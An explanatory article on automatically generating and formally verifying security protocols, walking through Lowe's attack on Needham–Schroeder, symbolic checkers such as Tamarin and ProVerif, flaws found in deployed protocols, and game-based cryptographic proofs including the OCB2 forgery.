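# Automatic generation of security protocols by AI systems: what it can do, how results are verified, and the risks

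## What is a security protocol, and what does it mean to generate one automatically?

A security protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages that achieves a security goal, such as keeping a secret or proving an identity, even if an attacker interferes. A browser runs one, called TLS, each time it opens a secure web page, and a phone runs another when it joins a mobile network. The rules often fit on a few lines, but even experienced designers get them wrong, which is one reason to automate part of the work. Since about 2000, programs have generated protocols from a statement of what the protocol must achieve, which researchers call synthesis. Language models now also propose designs, write them in the languages of checking tools, and construct proofs about them.

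### Parties, keys and messages

The parties to a protocol, also called principals, may be people, computers or programs. Alice (A) usually opens the exchange and Bob (B) responds. The keys a party holds distinguish it from an impostor. In symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts a message, so Alice and Bob must share it. In public-key encryption, each party has a public key and a matching secret key. Anybody can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, but only Bob can decrypt it, using his secret key. Ciphers, hash functions and signature schemes are primitives, the basic building blocks of cryptography. A protocol designer normally takes them as given and decides who sends what, in which order and under which key.

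Designers write a protocol as a list of lines like this one:

A → B: {Na, A}pk(B)

Alice sends Bob a message with two fields, Na and her name, encrypted with Bob's public key, pk(B). Na is a nonce, a fresh random value that Alice generates. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, explained the word as "used only once". A session is one run of the protocol between particular parties, and a party can have several sessions open at once.

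*Protocol Security Verification Tutorial* (Mödersheim, 2018) defines the arrow between A and B to mean that A puts the message on an insecure medium and B waits for a message of the right form before going on. Nothing guarantees that the message arrives or that what B receives came from A. A and B are placeholders, and a dishonest person can fill either role under their own name. Mödersheim warns that many protocols turn out to have surprising attacks once the model allows for this.

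### The attacker

Needham and Schroeder assumed an intruder with a computer on every communication path, able to copy, alter, replay and invent messages. In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, Dolev and Yao (1983) turned a similar idea into a mathematical model, and the field's standard attacker is now named after them. A Dolev–Yao attacker obtains every message on the network. He is also a legitimate user, so he and other users can start sessions with each other. He can join and split messages and encrypt with any key he has, but he cannot break the cryptography, so he can decrypt a message only if he holds the right key. This kind of model is called symbolic because it treats messages as terms in an algebra, not as strings of bits that somebody might guess or tamper with.

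Even with these restrictions, the attacker can do a lot. Suppose Alice sends Bob a secret M, encrypted with Bob's key, and Bob confirms by sending M back, encrypted with Alice's key. The sender's and receiver's names are sent unencrypted. The attacker can intercept Alice's message and forward the encrypted part to Bob under his own name. Bob then follows the protocol and returns M encrypted with the attacker's key, so the attacker can read it. Dolev and Yao proved that the protocol becomes secure if each sender encrypts their name together with M. They also showed that it becomes insecure again if the sender first encrypts M by itself before adding the name, even though this extra layer of encryption looks harmless.

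### What a protocol should achieve

Secrecy is the easiest goal to write down. *Property Specification*, in the manual for the widely used protocol checker Tamarin, gives the usual form: if a party claims during a run that a value x is secret, the attacker never knows x unless he has obtained the long-term key of a party that was supposed to be honest.

Authentication takes more care, because "Bob knows that he is talking to Alice" can mean several things. The computer scientist Gavin Lowe arranged the meanings in a hierarchy in 1997, and Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*, restate it in logical formulas. Suppose Bob completes a run, apparently with Alice. Aliveness requires only that Alice has run the protocol at some time, with anybody. Weak agreement requires that she ran it apparently with Bob. Non-injective agreement adds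 that the two hold the same data, such as nonces or keys:

whenever Commit(B, A, n) occurs, Running(A, B, n) also occurs

Here Commit(B, A, n) records that Bob has finished a run, apparently with Alice, on the data n, and Running(A, B, n) records that Alice took part in a run with Bob on the same data. Injective agreement, the top of the hierarchy, forbids a second Commit on the same n, so an attacker cannot use one of Alice's runs to make Bob complete two.

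Choosing the level is part of the design. Wilson and colleagues point out that a definition that is too weak misses feasible attacks, while one that is too strong raises false alarms. For example, weak agreement is too strong for ordinary web browsing. The server proves its identity to the browser, but the browser does not prove the user's identity to the server, so weak agreement fails although nothing is wrong.

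Freshness means that a message belongs to the current session and was not replayed from an earlier one. In *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols*, Canetti, Meadows and Syverson recall a well-known failure in another protocol that Needham and Schroeder published in 1978, which used symmetric keys. An attacker with an old session key could replay the message that originally delivered it, and Bob would accept the old key as new. Nonces are the usual remedy, since a reply that contains a value Alice has just generated must have been created after that value.

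Forward secrecy means that an attacker who records today's traffic and steals the long-term keys next year should still be unable to work out today's session secrets.

### Three messages that stayed wrong for 17 years

The public-key protocol of Needham and Schroeder has seven messages. Four of them fetch public keys from a server, and Alice and Bob can skip those if they already have each other's keys. The other three do the authentication:

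1. A → B: {Na, A}pk(B)
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}pk(A)
3. A → B: {Nb}pk(B)

The reasoning behind it sounds convincing. Only Bob can open message 1, so when Na comes back in message 2, Alice concludes that Bob is there. Only Alice can open message 2, so when Nb comes back in message 3, Bob concludes that Alice is there. (The design has no forward secrecy. Message 2 carries both nonces under Alice's long-term key, and whoever steals the matching secret key later can read them from a recording.)

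Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed that Bob's conclusion is false. The attack begins when Alice, in good faith, opens a session with a dishonest user of the network, here called E. Below, E(A) stands for E posing as Alice, and a prime marks the messages of the session that E runs with Bob:

- 1. A → E: {Na, A}pk(E)
- 1′. E(A) → B: {Na, A}pk(B)
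- 2′. B → E(A): {Na, Nb}pk(A)
- 2. E → A: {Na, Nb}pk(A)
- 3. A → E: {Nb}pk(E)
- 3′. E(A) → B: {Nb}pk(B)

E decrypts Alice's opening message, which she meant for him, and re-encrypts its contents for Bob. Bob answers with a new nonce, Nb, encrypted under Alice's key. E cannot read this answer, so he passes it unchanged to Alice, and it has the form she expects from E. She decrypts it and sends Nb back under E's key. E can now read Nb and finish the session with Bob, who believes he has been dealing with Alice. Lowe adds that if Bob is a bank that takes knowledge of the two nonces as proof of identity, E can send an order to move £1000 from Alice's account to his own.

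The repair is one more field. Bob puts his own name into the second message:

2. B → A: {Na, Nb, B}pk(A)

When E forwards this to Alice, she finds Bob's name where she expects E's and stops.

In a follow-up paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe gave the original protocol to FDR, a general-purpose checking program, and tested each direction of authentication separately. The protocol passed the test of Alice's assurance about Bob but failed the test of Bob's assurance about Alice, and FDR printed the attack. In terms of the hierarchy above, Alice is alive and holds the same two nonces as Bob, but she believes that she shares them with somebody else. Because she is alive, a checker that tested only for aliveness would have passed the flawed protocol.

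The protocol's five encrypted fields stayed wrong for 17 years partly because the assumptions changed. Needham (2000), in *Keynote Address*, recalled that he and Schroeder had taken the principals to be honest people or correct programs in an environment that was "thoroughly wicked". Lowe's attack needs a dishonest principal, which that assumption ruled out. Canetti and colleagues likewise object to the common story that Needham and Schroeder tried and failed to defend against today's attacker model, since that model became standard only later. Anderson and Bond, in *Protocol Analysis, Composability and Computation*, make a similar point about the symmetric-key protocol, whose inventors claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders.

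This can't be the whole answer, because Dolev and Yao had made the attacker a legitimate user by 1983, twelve years before Lowe published the attack. In 1989, a paper Needham co-wrote included a proof of the protocol, but Lowe calls that proof incorrect. Needham and Schroeder also already knew the missing idea. For the symmetric-key protocol in the same 1978 article, they explain that the server's reply must contain the intended partner's name, because otherwise an intruder could steer Alice to the wrong person. They did not apply this precaution to message 2 of the public-key protocol. The attack more likely went unnoticed for so long because people read a protocol one session at a time, while the attack depends on two overlapping sessions that each look normal to Alice and Bob. The 1978 article ends by warning that protocols like these are prone to "extremely subtle errors" that normal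 operation is unlikely to reveal, and asks for techniques to verify them.

Lowe's proof that the repaired version is secure, which combines FDR with an argument by hand, also assumes that an attacker cannot alter an encrypted message without decrypting it. Some encryption schemes do allow this. An archived technical note, *Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*, gives an example using the plain form of RSA, a common public-key cipher. Multiplying a ciphertext by an encryption of the number 2 shifts the hidden text by one bit. If the attacker's name is Alice's name shifted by one bit, he can swap his own name for hers without reading the message. Alice then believes that Bob wants to talk to her, when Bob has only dealt with the attacker. The strict message formats that RSA standards recommend probably prevent this attack, but the symbolic model could not have revealed it.

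### The parts of an automatic generator

A program that generates protocols needs a specification of the goals, the attacker's powers, and what each party initially knows, including who holds which keys. A generator proposes candidate designs, and a checker such as Tamarin or ProVerif tests them one at a time. The checker may prove that a candidate meets the goals, or it may find an attack trace, a sequence of messages like Lowe's that violates one of the goals. On hard cases, some checkers keep running without reaching an answer. The system discards a broken candidate or returns the trace to the generator to guide the next attempt. Usually more than one design survives, so the system also needs a measure of resource use to choose between them. A language model can serve as the generator without changing the rest of the loop.

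One of the scales for measuring a protocol's overhead in Perrig and Song's slides, *A First Step towards the Automatic Generation of Security Protocols*, assigns 1 to sending a field or creating a nonce, 3 to a symmetric encryption or decryption, and 7 to a public-key one. Given the requirement of mutual authentication with public keys, their program returned Lowe's repaired protocol, except that the last message sends Nb unencrypted.

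This saves an encryption and is sound for authentication, because only Alice could have read Nb in the first place. But Needham and Schroeder had suggested using the two nonces afterwards as secret starting points for numbering the packets that Alice and Bob send each other, so that an intruder could not slip in a forged one. With the generated protocol, any eavesdropper learns the starting point for one of the two directions. The program removed the encryption because nobody had listed the secrecy of Nb as a requirement. A human designer might have kept it out of habit, but an optimiser can remove any protection that the specification doesn't require.

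### Designing, coding and inventing primitives

Reports that AI "writes cryptography" can refer to designing a protocol or to coding a known one. Designing a protocol means finding a sequence of messages that meets stated goals, and the loop just described can test the result. Coding a known protocol starts from a finished design, and the test is whether the program follows it, for instance whether Alice's software compares the Na it receives with the Na it sent. Even a flawless program for the 1978 protocol would be open to Lowe's attack, because the flaw is in the design.

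Inventing a primitive, such as a new cipher, requires yet another kind of evidence. Confidence in a cipher rests on years of failed attempts to break it, or on a proof that breaking it would solve a mathematical problem believed to be hard. A symbolic checker can't provide this evidence because it assumes that encryption is perfect. Programs have also automated the construction of encryption schemes from existing building blocks, a task that falls between designing protocols and inventing primitives.

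Computer scientists also use the word "protocol" for the rules by which a group of machines reach agreement even if some of them crash. Success at generating these crash-tolerant protocols is weak evidence that a system can generate security protocols, because a crashed machine just stops sending messages, whereas E picks the message that will fool Bob.

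## How does a machine search a protocol design for attacks?

An attacker can choose from infinitely many messages and open any number of sessions, so no checker can try every possibility. Symbolic checkers such as Tamarin and ProVerif instead leave blanks in messages and fill a blank only when an attack requires a particular value there. On many protocols the search then takes seconds, which is fast enough for a generator to use it to filter out flawed designs.

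### Messages and the attacker's deductions

In the symbolic model a message is a term, an expression built from names and function symbols. Alice's opening message {Na, A}pk(B) becomes

aenc(⟨Na, A⟩, pk(skB))

where aenc stands for public-key encryption, the angle brackets pair two values, and pk(skB) is the public key that matches Bob's secret key skB.

Equations give the function symbols their meaning. Cortier and Kremer (2017), in *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols*, use this one for decryption:

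adec(aenc(x, pk(y)), y) = x

Under the model's equations, decrypting with the matching secret key returns the plaintext, for any plaintext and key. Two terms are equal only if the equations make them equal, so an attacker who decrypts with the wrong key gets a term that never simplifies to anything useful.

Diffie–Hellman key exchange needs an equation of its own. Alice and Bob pick secrets a and b and send each other g^a and g^b, where g is public. Each then raises the received value to their own secret, and they reach the same key because

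exp(exp(g, a), b) = exp(exp(g, b), a)

This equation ensures that Alice and Bob compute the same key in the model. An attacker who has seen g^a and g^b still can't form the key without a or b. Cortier and Kremer describe the equation as minimal. Real exponentiation obeys other laws too, and attacks that depend on them won't appear in the model.

A program represents the Dolev–Yao attacker's powers to join, split, encrypt and decrypt messages as a short list of deduction rules, which the attacker can apply in sequence. Suppose he has seen ⟨k1, k2⟩, ⟨k3, a⟩ and a value n encrypted under the compound key ⟨k1, k3⟩. He can split both pairs, join k1 to k3 to form the key, and decrypt n. The program can check in polynomial time whether he can derive a given term from the messages he has seen, because the shortest derivation uses only pieces of those messages and of that term. It is harder to work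 out which messages he can trick honest parties into sending him.

### Protocol steps as rules, goals as statements about traces

Tamarin represents the state of the world as a bag of facts, as Tamarin Prover's *Initial Example* explains, and a protocol step as a rule that removes some facts and adds others. Here, slightly simplified, is the rule by which Bob sends the second message of the Needham–Schroeder protocol:

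```
rule Bob_answers:
  [ !Secret(B, skB), !Public(A, pkA),
    In( aenc(<na, A>, pk(skB)) ), Fr(nb) ]
  --[ Running(B, A, <na, nb>) ]->
  [ Out( aenc(<na, nb>, pkA) ),
    Waiting(B, A, na, nb) ]
```

The first bracket lists what Bob needs: his secret key, Alice's public key, a message from the network in the form of message 1, and a fresh nonce nb. A rule can read facts marked with an exclamation mark without using them up. The last bracket lists what Bob produces, which is message 2 and a record of his progress. The attacker receives everything sent to Out and supplies everything that comes from In. Bob has never seen Alice's nonce, so na is a variable, and he accepts any value for it.

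The middle line is a label. It has no effect on the run but leaves a mark on the trace, and goals are statements about these marks. The agreement goal reads:

```
All x y t #i. Commit(x, y, t) @ i
  ==> (Ex #j. Running(y, x, t) @ j & j < i)
    | (Ex #r. Reveal(x) @ r)
    | (Ex #r. Reveal(y) @ r)
```

This is non-injective agreement with two additions. Running must come before Commit, and the goal doesn't apply if the attacker has either party's secret key. Reveal labels a rule that gives the attacker a party's secret key, which is how the model represents a dishonest party. Secrecy goals use another label, K(x), which Tamarin attaches to a built-in rule by which the attacker puts x on the network, so the attacker counts as knowing whatever he can send.

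The Running label in Bob's rule is used to check Alice's assurance about Bob. Checking Bob's assurance about Alice, which Lowe showed to be false, requires Running(A, B, ⟨na, nb⟩) on the rule where Alice sends message 3 and Commit(B, A, ⟨na, nb⟩) on the rule where Bob receives it. Placing these labels takes some thought, and students do it for the repaired protocol in a practical exam from Verimag, a laboratory in Grenoble.

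A "whenever" goal holds trivially if the event never happens, so Leonard (2025), in a blog post that works through a small Tamarin model, adds a lemma stating that at least one run exists in which Alice sends a message and Bob receives it. People who write protocols by hand rarely produce one that can't run, but a program easily might, and a protocol that nobody ever finishes satisfies every agreement goal. OFMC, Mödersheim's checker, catches some of these cases early by rejecting protocols that require a party to send a message they couldn't construct from what they know.

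### Working backwards to Lowe's attack

To test Bob's assurance, Tamarin assumes that it fails and works backwards from the failure. Bob has committed to a run with Alice on ⟨na, nb⟩, neither of their keys has leaked, and Alice never ran with Bob on those nonces. The tool now looks for every possible origin of each message that somebody received. With the side branches left out, the search runs as follows:

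1. Bob committed, so he received {nb}pk(B), and before that he sent {na, nb}pk(A).
2. If Alice had sent {nb}pk(B) in answer to Bob, she would have been running with him, which contradicts the assumption. The attacker must have built the message himself, so he knew nb.
3. Bob only ever sent nb inside {na, nb}pk(A), which the attacker can't open. Alice must have opened it and passed nb on. The only rule that does this is her last step, which encrypts nb for the party she believes she is talking to. Call that party X.
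4. X can't be Bob, again because Alice would have been running with him. The attacker read nb, so he holds X's secret key.
5. Alice accepted na as a nonce she had made for X, so she must have opened the session with {na, A}pk(X). The attacker can decrypt this, learn na and build the first message that Bob received.

Every message now has an origin, and the steps, read forwards, are Lowe's attack, with X as the dishonest user. Without being told to consider two sessions, the tool added the one between Alice and X because an earlier step had to supply nb.

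If Bob puts his name into message 2, step 3 forces X to be Bob. Every branch of Tamarin's search then ends in a contradiction, which gives a proof that covers any number of sessions.

### Why ProVerif can report false attacks

ProVerif describes the same protocol through what the attacker can learn. It translates his abilities and the protocol steps into Horn clauses, which are implications with a single conclusion. In Cortier and Kremer's version, with the variables renamed, Bob's answer becomes

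att(aenc(⟨y, x⟩, pk(skB))) → att(aenc(⟨x, nb[x, y]⟩, y))

Here att(t) means that the attacker can learn t, x is the nonce that Bob receives, and y is the public key of the supposed sender, which also serves as the sender's name. An attacker who can produce a suitable first message learns Bob's reply. Bob's nonce is secret if no chain of clauses ends with the attacker learning it. To look for such a chain, ProVerif merges clauses into new ones that skip several steps, then searches backwards through them. For the 1978 protocol, it finds a chain that follows the same steps as Lowe's attack.

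The attacker can use a clause any number of times, so the analysis covers unlimited sessions, but it loses precision. Bob's nonce appears as nb[x, y], a function of what he received, so two runs with identical inputs produce the same "fresh" value. The clauses also allow a party to repeat a step that it would really take only once. Cortier and Kremer give the example of a protocol that publishes two encrypted nonces, decrypts one ciphertext on request, and reveals a secret to anybody who presents both nonces. The secret is safe because the protocol decrypts only one of the nonces. In the clauses, the decryption step can be repeated, so ProVerif reports an attack that can't happen.

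These errors run in one direction only. If ProVerif finds no chain, the secret really is safe in the original model, and Cortier and Kremer say that false attacks are rare on practical examples, at least for simple secrecy goals. Tamarin keeps track of which steps have happened and which nonces are new, so its attack traces are genuine traces of the model. But its search may go on forever, and a user then has to supply intermediate lemmas or choose steps by hand. (ProVerif doesn't always stop either.)

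Writing lemmas by hand for ten thousand candidates is impractical, so a generator is limited to what the checker can do without human help. A system that discards failures loses a sound design whenever ProVerif reports a false attack, which hardly matters if there are plenty of other sound designs. False attacks matter more in a system that feeds the trace back to the generator, which would then try to repair a fault that doesn't exist.

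### How hard the problem is

With unlimited sessions, even secrecy is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every protocol. Cortier and Kremer show this by encoding the Post correspondence problem, which is undecidable, as a protocol. The problem is to decide, given a list of word pairs, whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, produces the same text when the first words are joined together as when the second words are. The protocol gives out the pairs in encrypted form and lengthens any encrypted pair that somebody sends back. The attacker can get the secret only by building a pair whose two words are identical, so a program that always judged secrecy correctly could also solve the Post correspondence problem. The construction doesn't need nonces.

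The question becomes decidable when the number of sessions is fixed, even though the attacker can still choose from infinitely many messages. Rusinowitch and Turuani proved in 2001 that finding an attack on secrecy is NP-complete in this case, under the usual assumptions of perfect encryption and the deduction rules above. A proposed attack can be checked quickly, but finding one probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

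One method for the bounded problem is to fix an order of steps and list what the attacker must be able to construct at each point. Suppose Alice writes to a dishonest user, Bob answers a message that seems to come from Alice, and Alice then answers the dishonest user. The attacker has to construct the message that Bob receives, then the one that Alice receives, and finally Bob's nonce, nb. Two values are unknown, the nonce that Bob receives and the second nonce that Alice receives. Setting the first to Alice's nonce and the second to Bob's satisfies all the constraints and gives Lowe's attack.

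The number of possible orders of steps grows very fast with the number of sessions. In the three-message protocol, Alice and Bob take two steps each. One session allows 6 orders, two allow 2,520 and three allow 7,484,400, before the tool prunes any and without counting the choice of who talks to whom. Cortier and Kremer say that bounded tools can typically check two or three sessions in reasonable time. By default, OFMC tries one session, then two, and so on, so on a correct protocol it never stops unless the user sets a limit. Passing at three sessions is good evidence that a protocol is secure, but not proof, because an attack might need a fourth.

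A generator should probably use a quick bounded search to reject most candidates, then attempt an unbounded proof for the survivors. *Automated Analysis of Protocols that use Authenticated Encryption* (Cremers, Dax and colleagues, 2023) reports timings for automatic Tamarin runs on many variants of existing protocols. The 1,404 runs, each limited to 60 seconds, took 17 hours and 29 minutes, or about 45 seconds per run. The attacks and weaknesses in the paper's summary each took 8 seconds or less to find. At the average rate, 10,000 candidates would take about five days if run one after another, and less on several machines. Small generated protocols should be quicker to analyze than these variants.

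The system can reject bad designs quickly, so it spends most of its time on proofs and on searches that time out. A timeout doesn't show whether the protocol is secure. If the system counts timeouts as failures, it will favour designs that are easy to prove secure, which may not be the best ones.

### What the tools have found in deployed protocols

Automated analysis has a strong record of finding flaws in protocols that people designed by hand. Cortier and Kremer recount that Armando and colleagues modelled Google's single sign-on in 2008 and discovered that a dishonest service provider could impersonate its users at another provider, a flaw Google then corrected. Basin and colleagues found faults in ISO/IEC 9798, an international standard for authentication, and the revised standard includes their repairs. Another team built a tool that reads the configuration of a hardware security token,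 searches a model of it for attacks and tries them on the device. The tool found previously unknown attacks on more than ten commercial tokens.

Researchers analyzed TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS, before the standard was final. In *Automated Analysis and Verification of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat, Scott and van der Merwe (2016) used Tamarin to prove that a draft met its main goals. They then added a proposed mechanism that let clients authenticate later in a session, and found that an attacker could impersonate a client. The fix, similar to Lowe's, was to make the client's signature cover more of the context.

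A phone and a 5G network authenticate each other using the 5G AKA protocol. Basin, Dreier and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* that some of the protocol's critical goals hold only under assumptions that the standard doesn't state. A protocol generator would have the same problem, because it can't meet a goal that depends on an unstated assumption.

EMV is the standard for chip and contactless payment cards. In *The EMV Standard: Break, Fix, Verify*, Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo (2021) found that a criminal with somebody else's Visa card could make contactless payments above the PIN limit without knowing the PIN. They built a phone app that carried out the attack, and they proved that their proposed repairs prevent it.

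Apple's PQ3, which protects iMessage conversations, was a harder test of the method because its keys keep changing. Two mechanisms called ratchets replace the keys as the conversation goes on, so a model of PQ3 has to include loops that can repeat any number of times. Linker, Sasse and Basin (2025), in *A Formal Analysis of Apple's iMessage PQ3 Protocol*, used Tamarin to produce machine-checked proofs that cover both ratchets, including these loops. They note that some people had thought symbolic provers could not handle such loops.

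Some security goals don't suit this method. In *Oblivious Digital Tokens*, Liskij, Ding and colleagues (2025) designed a digital version of the red cross emblem, which marks computers, such as a hospital's, as protected from cyber-attack in wartime. They proved in Tamarin that nobody can move the emblem to an unprotected machine. The design also requires that nobody can notice an attacker checking for the emblem, and that the check leaks nothing about the machine. They assessed the first of these requirements by analysing the surrounding system and the second with statistics.

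### What perfect cryptography hides

A symbolic proof assumes that ciphertexts have no properties beyond those in the equations. Cremers and colleagues tested that assumption on authenticated encryption, which hides a message and lets the receiver detect tampering. TLS, Wi-Fi and most messaging apps use it. It takes a key k, a nonce n, a header h that travels unencrypted, and the message m. In the usual model, enc(k, n, h, m) can't equal a ciphertext made from any other inputs, but many real schemes allow such collisions. Cremers and colleagues list eleven constructions, of which six lack full collision resistance, including the widely used AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305. They think two others have it, although no proof is known.

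Facebook had this problem with a feature for reporting abusive attachments in encrypted chats. A malicious sender could create one encrypted attachment that decrypted to abusive material under one key and to something innocent under another, and so escape the report. The encryption scheme, AES-GCM, still kept messages secret and detected tampering, but the reporting protocol also relied on a property that AES-GCM doesn't have.

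The remedy in the model is to write the missing behaviour down as another equation:

enc(c1(n, h, m1, m2), n, h, m1) = enc(c2(n, h, m1, m2), n, h, m2)

For any two messages, the new functions c1 and c2 give the attacker a pair of keys that produce the same ciphertext. With this equation, Tamarin found the Facebook attack in seconds.

No equation can express the effect of using a nonce twice, so the team added a rule that gives the attacker the key once they hold two different ciphertexts made with the same key and nonce. For many schemes this exaggerates the damage, since a repeated nonce may reveal only how two messages differ. With this rule, Tamarin rediscovered a known attack on YubiHSM, a hardware device that stores keys. The exaggeration makes the search more thorough but brings back false attacks, so someone must check by hand whether a trace would work against the real scheme.

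The method also found previously unreported behaviour. In the design of WhatsApp's group chats, a dishonest member could send a single encrypted message that different members would read differently. Whether this works in practice depends on the app's message format, which isn't public. WhatsApp replied that the behaviour was outside its threat model, and that a variant would still be possible with a different encryption scheme. In Web Push, a standard for browser notifications, a server could send one notification with two valid readings and later deny the one the user acted on. Cremers and colleagues don't call these findings attacks, because preventing them was never one of the protocols' stated security goals.

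Checking for all these weaknesses takes a long time because they can occur together, and ten of them already give 1,024 combinations for each protocol. Cremers and colleagues skipped combinations whose result follows from an earlier one, but eight protocols and three variants still needed about 128 runs each, or roughly an hour and a half per protocol. At that rate, 10,000 candidates would take almost two years on the same setup, so a generator could run the full check only on its final candidates. The check would be worth running on those because the output includes the weakest set of flaws that breaks each goal, which a designer can use to work out which properties the encryption scheme must have.

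The richer model still contains only the weaknesses that people have put into it. Cremers and colleagues could represent an attacker who replaces the contents of a ciphertext outright when a program decrypts before checking for tampering, but not, in general, one who flips chosen bits of a message he can't read. Their models therefore don't cover a known attack on SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote machines, in which the attacker injects a piece of a ciphertext and learns its contents from the error messages.

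## How is a protocol proved secure against attackers with limited computing power?

In the computational model, the attacker can run any program that finishes in a reasonable time, rather than only choosing from a fixed list of moves. Messages are strings of bits, and the attacker can guess them, flip bits in them or look for statistical patterns. A proof starts from a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and shows that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve that problem quickly.

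### Games and advantage

Cryptographers define security through a game between the attacker and a challenger, a program that plays the honest parties. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, describes the usual game for public-key encryption. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker chooses two messages. The challenger flips a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext, and the attacker guesses which message it contains. Blind guessing is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the distance from one half:

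advantage = |Pr[the guess is right] − 1/2|

The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter, such as key length. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial in that parameter.

This requirement is stronger than secrecy in the symbolic model, where the attacker either knows a term or doesn't. An attacker who could learn just the first bit of a message could win this game every time by choosing two messages that differ in that bit.

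In games for protocols, the attacker has more moves. In a typical game for key exchange, he can start sessions, change or drop messages, and steal some of the keys. He then receives either the key of a session he hasn't compromised or a random string, and has to tell which.

### Turning an attack into a solution

ElGamal encryption turns Diffie–Hellman key exchange into a cipher. Alice's secret key is a random number x and her public key is g^x. To send her a message m, Bob picks a random y and sends g^y together with g^(xy)·m. Alice computes g^(xy) from g^y and x, then divides by it to recover m.

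Shoup proves that this is secure under the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption. The assumption is that no efficient program can distinguish the triple (g^x, g^y, g^(xy)) from (g^x, g^y, g^z), where x, y and z are random.

The proof compares two games. In Game 0, the real one, the challenger multiplies the message by g^(xy). In Game 1, it multiplies the message by g^z instead. Since z is random and appears nowhere else, the Game 1 ciphertext contains no information about the message, so the attacker guesses correctly exactly half the time.

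Suppose an attacker guesses right 60% of the time in Game 0. Then a program D can use this attacker to attack DDH. D receives a triple, uses it to play the challenger against the attacker, and outputs 1 if the attacker guesses right. If the triple has the form (g^x, g^y, g^(xy)), the attacker is playing Game 0 and D outputs 1 with probability 60%. If the last element is random, the attacker is playing Game 1 and the probability is 50%. D therefore distinguishes the two kinds of triple and runs about as fast as the attacker, so no such attacker exists if DDH is hard.

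Cryptographers call this argument a reduction. It assumes that DDH is hard to solve, so if somebody finds a fast way to solve it, the proof remains correct but no longer shows that the protocol is secure.

### Chains of small changes

Most proofs need more than two games. Shoup advises making each change small enough to analyze easily, and finds that three kinds of change usually suffice. The first kind, used in the ElGamal proof, is one that an attacker could notice only by solving a hard problem. The second, called a bridging step, rewrites a game in an equivalent form to prepare for the next change. The third involves a failure event F. If two games run identically unless F happens, the attacker's chances of winning them differ by at most Pr[F]. Adding the maximum differences from all the steps gives a bound on the attacker's advantage.

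A common example concerns block ciphers such as AES, which encrypt blocks of n bits. Under a fixed key, a block cipher is a permutation, because two different blocks never encrypt to the same result. Proofs often replace the cipher with a random permutation and then replace that with a random function, whose outputs are independent and may repeat. The cost of the second replacement depends on q, the number of blocks that the attacker sees encrypted. Shoup's argument has three games:

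1. The challenger answers the attacker's queries with a random permutation. All the queries are different.
2. For each query, the challenger draws a random n-bit value. If it has already used that value as an answer, it picks an unused one instead. This is just another way of producing a random permutation.
3. The challenger stops checking for repeats, so the answers now come from a random function.

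The last two games differ only if two of the random values coincide. There are q(q − 1)/2 pairs of values, and each pair coincides with probability 1/2^n, so the cost is at most

q²/2^(n+1)

For a cipher with 128-bit blocks and q = 2^48, or 4.5 petabytes of data, the bound is 2^96/2^129 = 2^−33, about one in 8.6 billion. With 64-bit blocks and q = 2^32, or only 34 gigabytes, the bound is 2^64/2^65 = 1/2, which gives almost no protection. The true chance of a repeat is then about 39%, so a loose bound isn't the only problem.

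A protocol designer can use such a bound to decide how much data to encrypt before changing keys. A symbolic proof can't provide this number, because a symbolic model assumes the cipher stays secure no matter how much data it encrypts.

### A standard with a broken proof

A chain of games can fail at any step, and reviewers can miss the failure. In *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs*, Bellare and Rogaway wrote games as programs to try to make the steps easier to check. Two games are "identical until bad" if their code differs only in what happens after a flag called bad becomes true, which anybody can verify by comparing the code. They also supported the cryptographer Shai Halevi's call for software to help people write and verify such proofs. Other cryptographers later found several errors in the paper's own proof about triple encryption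 and repaired it.

OCB2, a method of authenticated encryption that works with any block cipher, had a more serious problem. Its designer published it with a security proof in 2004, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed that an attacker who sees the encryption of one suitable message can forge another.

Write E for the block cipher under the secret key and ⊕ for adding two strings bit by bit without carrying. OCB2 encrypts the nonce to get a secret value L and derives masks 2L, 4L and so on, one for each block. The multiplication follows special rules, under which 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L. For a message with two full blocks M1 and M2, the ciphertext is

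C1 = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M1)

C2 = M2 ⊕ E(4L ⊕ len)

where len is a fixed string that encodes the length of a full block. The first block has a mask on both sides of E, but the last has one only on the inside. A one-block message M has just a last block, so its ciphertext is M ⊕ E(2L ⊕ len). Its tag, which the receiver uses to detect tampering, is E(6L ⊕ M).

The attack described by Inoue and Minematsu takes a few additions:

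1. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a two-block message whose first block is len. He knows the second block, M2.
2. He sends the receiver a one-block ciphertext, C1 ⊕ len, with the tag M2 ⊕ C2 and the same nonce.
3. To decrypt it, the receiver computes E(2L ⊕ len). This equals C1 ⊕ 2L, because the first block was len, so the ciphertext decrypts to 2L ⊕ len.
4. The correct tag for that message is E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ len), which simplifies to E(4L ⊕ len). This is the value that hid M2 in the original message, so it equals M2 ⊕ C2.

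The receiver accepts the forgery every time, whichever block cipher is in use. The forged message also reveals L, which makes further forgeries easier.

The original proof had two parts. The first showed that nobody can distinguish the masked cipher from an ideal version, provided that a mask used on both sides of E is never also used only on the inside. The second showed that OCB2 would be secure if it used the ideal version. But nobody had checked that OCB2 always meets the condition in the first part, and the forgery breaks it because the sender uses 2L on both sides of E and the receiver then uses it only on the inside.

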